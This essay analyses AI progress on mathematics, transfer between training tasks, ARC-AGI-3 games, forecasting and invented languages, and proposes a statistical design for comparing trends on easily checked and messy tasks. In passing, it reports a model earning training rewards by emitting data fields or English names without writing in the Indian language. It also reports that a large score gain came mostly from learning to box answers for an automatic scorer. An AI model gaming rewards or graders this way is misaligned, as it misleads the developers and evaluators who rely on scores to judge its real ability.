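Mathematical problems differ in how easily someone can check a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes only those for which a program can check a proposed solution, which leaves out many that need a long written argument. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October results. People have to read the rest, and Wilton expected that to take months for the problems he cared about. So the model could produce proofs that were slow for people to check, but it may still have had useful feedback while it worked, since AI can look for gaps in an argument one step at a time. Price, who says he can't verify the proofs himself, gets better ones by asking a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each attempt.

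The write-ups were often much worse than the mathematics. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and when she asked Astra what one central component achieved, the model had to piece the answer together from claims all over the paper. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that a person could learn anything from the paper. Code that passed every test in the software studies often had similar quality problems.

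Wouter van Doorn, an amateur mathematician who now credits AI with most of the ideas in many of his papers, told Quanta Magazine that his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. If the readability of AI proofs improves as fast as the proofs themselves have, that would be some evidence of progress on a quality that is hard to check.

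Mathematicians also do work that a list of solved problems leaves out. Nicholas Williams pointed out after the October release that they have to decide what the good conjectures should be. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing human understanding as the real product of mathematics and calling theorems and proofs the "residue". Whether or not that is right, evaluators can easily count theorems but have to rely on opinion to judge their importance. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI describes relying on mathematicians to sort its problems by significance.

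Choosing a good question takes the kind of judgment that METR found models lacked when they designed evaluations. The October release doesn't show whether, or how quickly, AI is getting better at choosing questions, because the model was answering ones that people had already thought worth asking.

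## Whether gains carry over to tasks outside the training

AI models have solved problems in many areas of mathematics, but their developers have not said which areas they trained the models on. If OpenAI paid experts to write training problems in topology, number theory and group theory, its results are an example of coverage, where a developer trains a model on more kinds of task and it improves at each one. If training in number theory also made the model better at topology, that part of the gain is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

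Someone who needs a theorem proved benefits whether AI systems have improved generally or only on tasks that suit them. The distinction matters for tasks that nobody has trained on, because training can improve performance on those only through transfer. Transfer should be strong and widespread if the "deep" reading of correlated benchmark scores is right, and weak if the "contingent" reading is.

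Outsiders seldom know what data a company trained its model on, so they look for clues. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, found one when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers that stood for colours. In its reasoning, it correctly treated 3 as green, although the prompt had not explained the colours or named the test. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls this strong evidence that the training data contained many such puzzles. But it doesn't show how much those puzzles raised the model's score, or whether Google included them on purpose.

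### Experiments where the training is known

Researchers can avoid this problem by doing the training themselves. They take an open model, train it further on one kind of task, usually with automatically checked answers, and test it on another kind before and after the training.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) did this in *GlyphBench* with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained three versions from the same starting point with the same recipe, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. They then tested each version on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks that a program can check.

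| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | – |
| Code | 58.98% | 2.94 points |
| Mathematics | 62.29% | 6.25 points |
| Games | 63.48% | 7.44 points |

All three kinds of training helped. The games required a series of moves, while the test problems called for a direct answer, so the model had learned more than how to play. Some of the transfer was to similar tasks, though, because the test includes games and grid puzzles, and the game-trained version did best on both. Training on code, where AI companies have concentrated, helped least. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tried harder tests of competition mathematics and software repair, but the changes in performance were too uncertain to show whether anything had carried over.

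Other experiments have had mixed results on whether training in mathematics improves performance on other tasks. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites neuroscience research suggesting that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning, which is a reason to hope it might do the same for AI. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics made modest, fairly consistent gains on other mathematics tests but improved much less outside the subject. The largest models in the study, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on.

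*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.07% to 24.08% but made it worse at coding. *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it trained on them. It got better at mathematics whichever of four subjects it trained on.

The two studies used different puzzles and models, which may explain why their results disagree. Gains seem to carry over more reliably between closely related tasks. When *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks from one category, the model consistently improved on another task from that category that was left out of the training.

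Transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning with models that learned by imitating worked answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on tasks outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often lost skills they had before. An experiment that found little transfer from imitation would therefore be a poor guide to today's reasoning models.

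### Better answers in English, worse in Indian languages

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, November 2026) shows how uneven transfer can be, even within one task. The study examined a model that works in English and eight Indian languages and uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The developers trained it with rewards for mathematics, structured data, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions.

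They then tested it on answering questions with a phrase from a passage, a task that the training had not directly rewarded. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the answer overlaps with the correct phrase. It rose by 11.71 points in English but fell by 19.32 points in the Indian languages.

The model still improved on some tasks in Indian languages. Its score on one multiple-choice exam rose by 21.81 points, and its translations from English improved considerably. Raj and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training carried over broadly in English, but helped in Indian languages only on tasks that resembled the training. The model could also earn many of the rewards by producing only data fields or English names, without writing in an Indian language. When it answered the same prompt in both scripts, its answers in the Latin alphabet earned higher rewards on average. This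 is only a correlation, since the answers could have differed in other ways.

The developers trained a second version with added Indian-language instructions and a reward for using the right language. Exact answers on the Indian-language passages rose from 12.86% to 32.00%, but the score on a coding benchmark fell by 13.06 points. The second version was better at a neglected skill but worse at another that the company might care about. Because the two versions also differed in several other ways, the study doesn't show which change caused either effect.

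The same study also shows how a change in answer format can complicate measures of transfer. The first version's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 36.07 points. The scoring program looks for a final answer in a box, and the model had learned to provide one 91.6% of the time, up from 55.2%. Accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%, so about 95% of the measured gain was associated with the increase in boxed answers. Some of the answers the model had earlier left unboxed may have been wrong, so its mathematical ability may still have improved.

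A model that only learns to mark its final answer clearly could score higher on many unrelated tests, which would look like transfer of reasoning. The risk is greatest when the untrained model scores very low, as with the 9.07% on puzzles. Researchers could check for this by having a person or a more flexible program grade every answer regardless of format.

### What small models can say about large ones

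The leading companies' models are almost certainly far larger than those in the experiments, and they train on many more tasks. A large model might find connections between subjects that a small one misses. Training on thousands of kinds of task might also teach general habits, such as checking work, that 100 mathematics problems can't. But greater size didn't guarantee more transfer in the experiments, where the 14-billion-parameter models were the ones that got worse at the logic puzzle.

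Even in these experiments, the researchers know only the last stage of training. They didn't choose the huge amount of text that the open models first learned from, and further training may bring out a skill that a model already had. *When Domains Interact* describes its results as training that activates an existing ability.

The experiments also mostly tested tasks that a program can grade. They show that training on one AI-friendly task can improve performance on another, which is evidence against the idea that models learn only the exact tasks they train on. To test premise three, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics and code, then have people judge its work on a task such as giving business advice.

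### Games without instructions

Another approach is to build a test so unfamiliar that developers are unlikely to have trained on anything close to it. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell and sometimes undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and then plan a series of moves. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games.

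The test measures how few actions a player needs. The score for each completed level is

min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human benchmark gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The test stops an attempt at about five times the human number, at which point a completed level would still earn roughly 4%. A model that scores below 1% overall must therefore be failing to finish most levels, not merely finishing them slowly.

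All the leading models scored 0.50% or less in March, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Two ways to run the same model

Scores rose very quickly, but they depend on the software around the model. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. An adapted setup also carries over its hidden reasoning, and summarises older parts of the game when the record gets too long.

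| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the final 100% from ARC Prize's *Results*. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's 70.3% figure in a November blog post.

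In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so the model had to work out each game afresh after every move. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and neither gives the model hints about the games. But ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare developers, according to The Decoder.

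The adapted result is more useful to a buyer, who wants to know how well a model works with the tools its developer provides. A researcher comparing models or measuring progress needs the same setup throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% came from the same model. Comparing 99.9% with the older model's 7.8% would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the setup. On the standard setup alone, the best score still rose from 0.50% to 70.3% in eight months.

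That rise counts strongly against the view that AI improves only on completely specified tasks, because the games have no specification. But the games are AI-friendly in several other ways. They are self-contained, mistakes do no lasting harm, and players find out at once when they complete a level. The foundation acknowledges that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He thought nobody knew how robustly it could model unfamiliar situations, and he expected it to do best where answers can be checked.

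A model's score can also depend on how a game is presented. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of symbols, 3.7% with pictures, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Its success on ARC-AGI-3's grids may therefore not carry over to similar problems in another format.

### Whether developers could have trained for the games

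Developers could have trained on similar games. A company can have one model invent thousands of them and reward another model for winning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, either deliberately or by accident. GlyphBench alone offers more than 360 game tasks for training, displayed as grids of symbols. After training on 100 of them, the small Qwen model's average score on new versions of those games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

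People can also build a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation ran a competition for open-source entries, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. An earlier prize-winning entry from the same team used a small open model that ARC Prize describes as treating each game like an interactive coding problem. That entry's ability came partly from the model's skill at code and partly from the people who thought of using it that way.

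The foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Designers also treated two games as too similar if a single short program could solve both. Software that researchers built around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. Narrow preparation doesn't help much across these games, though training on thousands of varied ones might.

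The private games could also leak, because the foundation has to send 55 of them through companies' servers to test their models. Its agreements forbid the companies to keep the data, and it compares public and private scores for signs of overfitting. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the March paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the 55.

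Scores on the foundation's older puzzles suggest that skill at one kind of unfamiliar task doesn't automatically carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. But on ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. A difference in setup probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The results don't list the setup each model used, but better settings only tripled the score in OpenAI's experiment.

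Craftax, a different game, provides a partial check on whether OpenAI trained narrowly for ARC-AGI-3. With the same supporting software and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% of the possible reward and GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4%. This large improvement makes a narrow focus on ARC-AGI-3 less likely, although Astra played only once and Craftax has been public since 2024. OpenAI may still have trained on games in general, so the result can't show whether the gain comes from wider ability or from training on many games.

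### Invented languages

Researchers can also test models on unfamiliar tasks by inventing languages. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described fictional languages to several models in plain English, without examples of correct output. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so a model that relied on which words usually go together would tend to get the answer wrong.

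In one group of tasks, models translated a text according to the rules, and the researchers compared the result with an answer key. In another, the researchers checked whether a model used a feature because the instructions called for it or only because the prompt had mentioned it. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule. On most rules, most models' outputs shifted in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched the key exactly.

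The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking, OLMo, and a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, well before the best models of late 2026. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show only that some language models can follow new rules that conflict with familiar patterns, not to compare kinds of model. The study therefore counts against the most extreme version of premise two, in which models can only repeat surface patterns from their training. It did not measure how fast the ability is improving. An evaluator could do so by giving the same languages to models from successive years, as long as neither the descriptions nor the answers had been published.

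### Forecasts of events that have not happened

An AI can't have memorised the outcome of a future event, such as next month's election. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional human forecasters on questions about such events. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, and those of the ten AI systems with the best results on other questions into another. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems.

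The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the right answer a probability about 1.22 times as high, such as 61% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the professionals' average lead in each tournament:

| Tournament | Professionals' lead per question |
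|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 points |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 points |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 points |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 points |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 points |

The professionals' lead over the bots fell from about 20 points to 0.26 in roughly a year, and the last two results are too close to show that the professionals were really ahead. However, the 20-point lead was the bots' worst result, and each tournament had only about a hundred shared questions. Metaculus thinks the true gap might have been about 15 points in all four of the early tournaments. Even if so, the gap has almost disappeared since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its separate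 benchmark too.

The best individual human forecasters may still be better than the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Some of the gain probably comes from better elicitation, meaning the prompts and software developers build around a model, rather than from better models. Metaculus enters simple bots that use nearly the same prompt each time, which makes it easier to compare the models inside them. When it scored these bots against one another in spring 2026, the top bot, which used GPT-5.1, averaged 11.32 points. One using the older o3 model averaged 8.46, and the margins of error overlapped. Metaculus's simple bots had placed first and second in the first two tournaments of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Other developers had built more elaborate systems that searched for news in several ways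 and combined many forecasts. A Metaculus survey found that such software makes a much larger difference when everyone is using leading models.

Training data can't contain the answers to forecasting questions about future events, but developers can still train models on old forecasting questions. Forecasting also suits AI well because the questions are written precisely, much of the useful evidence is in published text, and the answer is usually a probability or a number.

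Bots can't check a forecast before the event, so their progress in forecasting shows that AI can improve quickly even at tasks where it can't check its answers while doing the task. This progress is weaker evidence about messy work, because Metaculus defines what each question means before a bot sees it. By contrast, a manager who wants to know whether a merger will succeed first has to decide what counts as success and by when.

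## How to design a test that separates the two explanations

Forecasting questions and merger decisions differ in how precisely they are defined, in subject, in how long they take people and in how answers are judged. Most of the comparisons above also mix several differences, so they can't show which one causes a gap. A better test would compare tasks that are alike except for the features that help AI, and would measure performance on both groups over several generations of models.

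### The procedure

The evaluator first defines the population of tasks the test should represent, such as all the computer tasks that took a consulting firm's staff one to eight hours last year. They then draw tasks at random from the firm's records. If one kind of task is rare, they can collect extra examples and reweight the results afterwards.

Next, raters label each task's features without seeing any AI results. A rater who knows which tasks AI failed may label those as messy, and METR chose its messiness factors partly because it expected them to make tasks harder for models. At least two people should label each task independently and then discuss their disagreements. For a first comparison, a task could count as friendly if it can be checked automatically, has complete instructions and requires no outside context, and as unfriendly if none of these is true.

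The evaluator then pairs each unfriendly task with a friendly one that takes people about as long. Otherwise, the unfriendly tasks might be harder only because they are longer. People with the same familiarity with the work should time both kinds, since METR's outside contractors took several times as long as the maintainers of its code. Measured times are also better than estimates, but according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid set of human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Pairing works badly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where human time poorly predicts difficulty for AI, so the evaluator should use longer tasks or many more pairs.

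Several models with different release dates then attempt every task with the same tools and budget. Two models are not enough, because if the newer one happened to be unusually good at writing, the difference could look like a trend.

Before anyone sees the results, the evaluator publishes a plan listing the models and tasks to include, the method of analysis and how large a difference would matter. Otherwise the evaluator could try several analyses and report only the one they like.

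Finally, the evaluator keeps some tasks of both kinds secret. Developers can train on public tasks, most easily on those with automatic checks. If a trend gap appears on the public tasks but not on the secret ones, contamination is the likely cause. However, developers can still train on work similar to the secret tasks.

### A model with a level gap and a trend gap

The evaluator can fit this equation to the results:

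log-odds of success = a + s·t − g·U − d·U·t

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success. They are 0 at a 50% success rate, about 2 at 88% and about −2 at 12%. *t* is the model's release date, in years from the start of the comparison. *U* is 0 for friendly tasks and 1 for tasks that lack the friendly features.

On friendly tasks, the log-odds start at *a* and rise by *s* each year. On the other tasks, they start at *a* − *g* and rise by *s* − *d* each year, where *g* is the initial level gap and *d* is the trend gap. If *d* equaled *s*, AI would not be improving on the other tasks.

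Here are three invented results over one year:

| | Friendly tasks | Other tasks | s | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks keep pace | 50% to 88% | 12% to 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Other tasks lag | 50% to 88% | 12% to 18% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Friendly tasks near the ceiling | 88% to 98% | 12% to 50% | 1.9 | 4.0 | about 0 |

When AI improves just as fast on the unfriendly tasks, its log-odds of success rise by 2 on both kinds of task, although it is much worse at the unfriendly ones at both dates.

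When unfriendly tasks lag, their log-odds rise only from −2.0 to −1.5, about a quarter of the improvement on friendly tasks. In that case, the strong version of the claim is largely right.

Success rises by 10 percentage points on friendly tasks, which are near the ceiling, and by 38 on the others, so progress looks almost four times as fast on the unfriendly tasks. But the odds of success rise by a factor of 6.7 on friendly tasks and 7.3 on the others, so the two trends are almost the same.

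We can convert these numbers into time horizons. In the earlier example of METR's curve, each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds by 0.6. If that holds for both kinds of task, a rise in log-odds of 2 a year means the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, while the lagging tasks' horizon doubles only about every 15 months.

A *d* of zero would be strong evidence against premise three, though developers might have trained separately on both kinds of task.

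### Whether log-odds is the right scale

Log-odds account for the fact that a model scoring 88% can't gain another 38 points. They treat going from 12% to 50% as the same improvement as going from 50% to 88%, but the two may not take the same amount of extra ability. Lewis points out that this equivalence is an assumption of the S-shaped logistic curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. If the evaluator used a curve based on the normal distribution instead, the measured improvement in the ceiling example would be about a third larger on the other tasks than on the friendly ones.

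The best scale also depends on what the AI is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent of failures may be what matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all could be transformative. In the example where the other tasks keep pace, failures fell by a factor of 4.2 on friendly tasks and only 1.8 on the others, so someone choosing an autopilot would see a trend gap. Successes rose by a factor of 1.8 on friendly tasks and 4.2 on the others, so someone hoping for breakthroughs would see a gap in the other direction.

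The example where the other tasks lag doesn't have this problem, because friendly tasks improved more whether the change is measured in percentage points, odds, failures or successes. The evaluator's plan should therefore name several scales. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also suggests putting sample outputs side by side, so that readers can judge the improvement without a scale.

Guessing and faulty tasks distort every scale. A model that guesses at random will score about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. If 2% of the friendly tasks have faulty checks that reject every right answer, a model's log-odds of success on the friendly tasks can't rise above 3.9.

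Averaging success rates across tasks can also create a trend gap. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on half the unfriendly tasks and a 0.25% chance on the rest. A year later, the log-odds have risen by 2 on each of these tasks, so the chances are 88% and 1.8%. The average success rate has risen from 25% to 45%, but the log-odds of that average have risen by only 0.9. If the friendly tasks were all equally difficult and their log-odds also rose by 2, the *d* calculated from the averages would be 1.1, although the true value is zero.

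The evaluator should estimate each task's difficulty separately instead of comparing averages. Nguyen and Fithian's model does this, and it also treats tasks from the same family as related and gives less weight to repeated attempts at one task.

### Labelling what each task demands

Two tasks that take people equally long can still differ in ways unrelated to friendliness. For example, an unfriendly legal task may need more specialised knowledge than the friendly coding task paired with it. ADeLe, a method described in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), could help by rating each question on 18 demands. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

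Each rating runs from 0 to 5 or more. With each extra level, roughly a tenth as many people should be able to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions of each level. On a sample of 50 questions for each demand, its agreement with the ratings that human raters settled on after discussion averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

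Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. To test the predictions, they took pairs of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, and measured how often the program had given the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The program did it 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

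Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes its method as about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to be the paper's result for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and it measures how well the method ranked questions, not the share of its predictions that were right.

The ratings also help explain conflicting claims about whether AI can reason. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but OlymMATH requires much more of it.

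Fixed ratings are especially useful for measuring trends because a question's demand ratings stay the same when new models come out, whereas the factors found by factor analysis can change. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis looks for differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that nearly all of them have or nearly all of them lack. If every model in a comparison had poor judgment, judgment would not appear as a factor.

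ADeLe hasn't yet tested premise three, because Zhou and colleagues included only text questions with an objective answer that a language model could grade, and left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. Reasoning models did much better than other models at both logic and understanding people's minds, which suggests fairly wide gains, but only on questions of this kind. The set also has very few questions at level 5 or above, so it may be too easy for the best models of late 2026.

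An evaluator could still use the ratings to improve the matched test by training the prediction program on friendly tasks and applying it to unfriendly ones with similar demands. If a model did worse than predicted, the shortfall would measure the effect of the missing features. A shortfall that grew from one generation of models to the next would be a trend gap.

### Rewording the tasks

A model's score can depend on the exact wording of the questions. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions in five ways. They then gave the questions to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

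Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, compared seven small models' accuracy on original questions with their average accuracy on natural variations, which reworded the instructions and sometimes reordered the options. The two accuracies differed by up to 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original version than on average across the variations, while models from two other companies scored higher. The differences were generally smaller for GPT-4.1, a larger model.

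Average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 points, but that up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. Human reviewers checked a sample of the reworded questions and confirmed that nearly all of them asked exactly the same thing as the originals. These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

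If rewording lowered every model's log-odds by the same amount on both kinds of task, it would not affect *d*. But a style that suits newer models better on one kind of task would bias *d*, and adding more questions in the same style would not remove that bias. Jo and Wilson note that all of a benchmark's questions usually come from the same people or process, and each question has only one wording.

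The evaluator should write several versions of every task and average the results. Unfriendly tasks need particular care because someone rewording a vague request may be tempted to clarify it. Raters should label the new versions again to confirm that they are still vague.

### Features that occur together

Design jobs that can't be checked automatically often also have vague briefs and involve pictures. If AI improved slowly at such jobs, an evaluator could not tell which of these three features was responsible.

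One solution is to make four versions of the same job, combining a complete or vague brief with automatic tests that the AI can or cannot run. The same people grade all four results by the same standard. The evaluator can then replace *U* with a separate term for each feature, each with its own level gap and trend gap. A deliberately vague brief may not resemble a real client's, so the test should also include real tasks that lack only one feature.

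### Grading errors that flatten a trend

People will have to grade the unfriendly tasks, and they make mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, while the automatic checks on friendly tasks are perfect. If true success on the unfriendly tasks rises from 12% to 50%, the graders will record a rise from about 20% to 50%. The log-odds will seem to rise by 1.4 instead of 2, so grading errors alone will create a trend gap of 0.6.

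When success rates are low, wrongly accepting bad work causes most of the error because there is more bad work to accept. Wrongly rejecting good work matters less. If graders rejected 32% of good work, as METR's maintainers did with human-written code, but never accepted bad work, the false trend gap would be only about 0.2.

Several people should grade each result without knowing which model produced it, with old and new models' work mixed together so that changing standards affect both equally. They should also grade some examples of known quality, which reveal their error rate. If it is 10% in both directions, the evaluator can recover the true success rate:

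true rate = (recorded rate − 0.1) / 0.8

This correction makes random error 25% larger, so it works best with many tasks. The same people should also grade a sample of the friendly tasks, to check that any gap isn't just a difference in how people and programs grade.

### Too few hard tasks

With 50 tasks of each kind, the margin of error on *d* would be about 1.5, assuming the results are independent, so even the large trend gap in the lagging example would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 200 of each, the margin would fall to about 0.75.

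Showing that there is no important trend gap takes even more tasks. If the evaluator plans to treat any *d* between −0.5 and 0.5 as unimportant, they need at least 400 tasks of each kind. With four models and two graders for each result, that means 3,200 human judgments on the unfriendly tasks alone. An evaluator who runs a smaller study and finds no significant gap should report the margin of error and not conclude that the trends are the same.

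The tasks also need to cover a wide range of difficulty. If the old and new models both fail nearly every unfriendly task, or both pass nearly every friendly one, the evaluator learns little about the trend. The evaluator should try out tasks only on models outside the comparison, to avoid false gains from filtering. For very hard tasks, graders can rate the quality of unsuccessful attempts.

### Unequal elicitation

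Developers have spent years building tools that help AI write and test code, and much less time on tools for tasks such as negotiating a contract. If better coding software raises the newest model's success rate on friendly tasks from 80% to 88%, it adds 0.6 to *d*, even though the model hasn't changed.

Giving every model the same tools avoids this but can keep some models from performing their best, as ARC-AGI-3's standard and adapted setups showed. The evaluator could run every model both with a common setup and with the best setup they can build for it, putting equal effort into the setups for friendly and unfriendly tasks. If a trend gap appears only with the best setups, the tools probably explain it. For tasks with missing context, the setup should include somebody who answers the AI's questions, using the same prepared answers for every model. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators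 state which of these conditions they varied and which they held fixed.

The evaluator should also test old models with the new tools, which is difficult once a company has withdrawn those models. Models with downloadable weights remain available, so the test should include some. For the others, the evaluator should save the models' finished work so that people can at least grade it later alongside the work of newer models.
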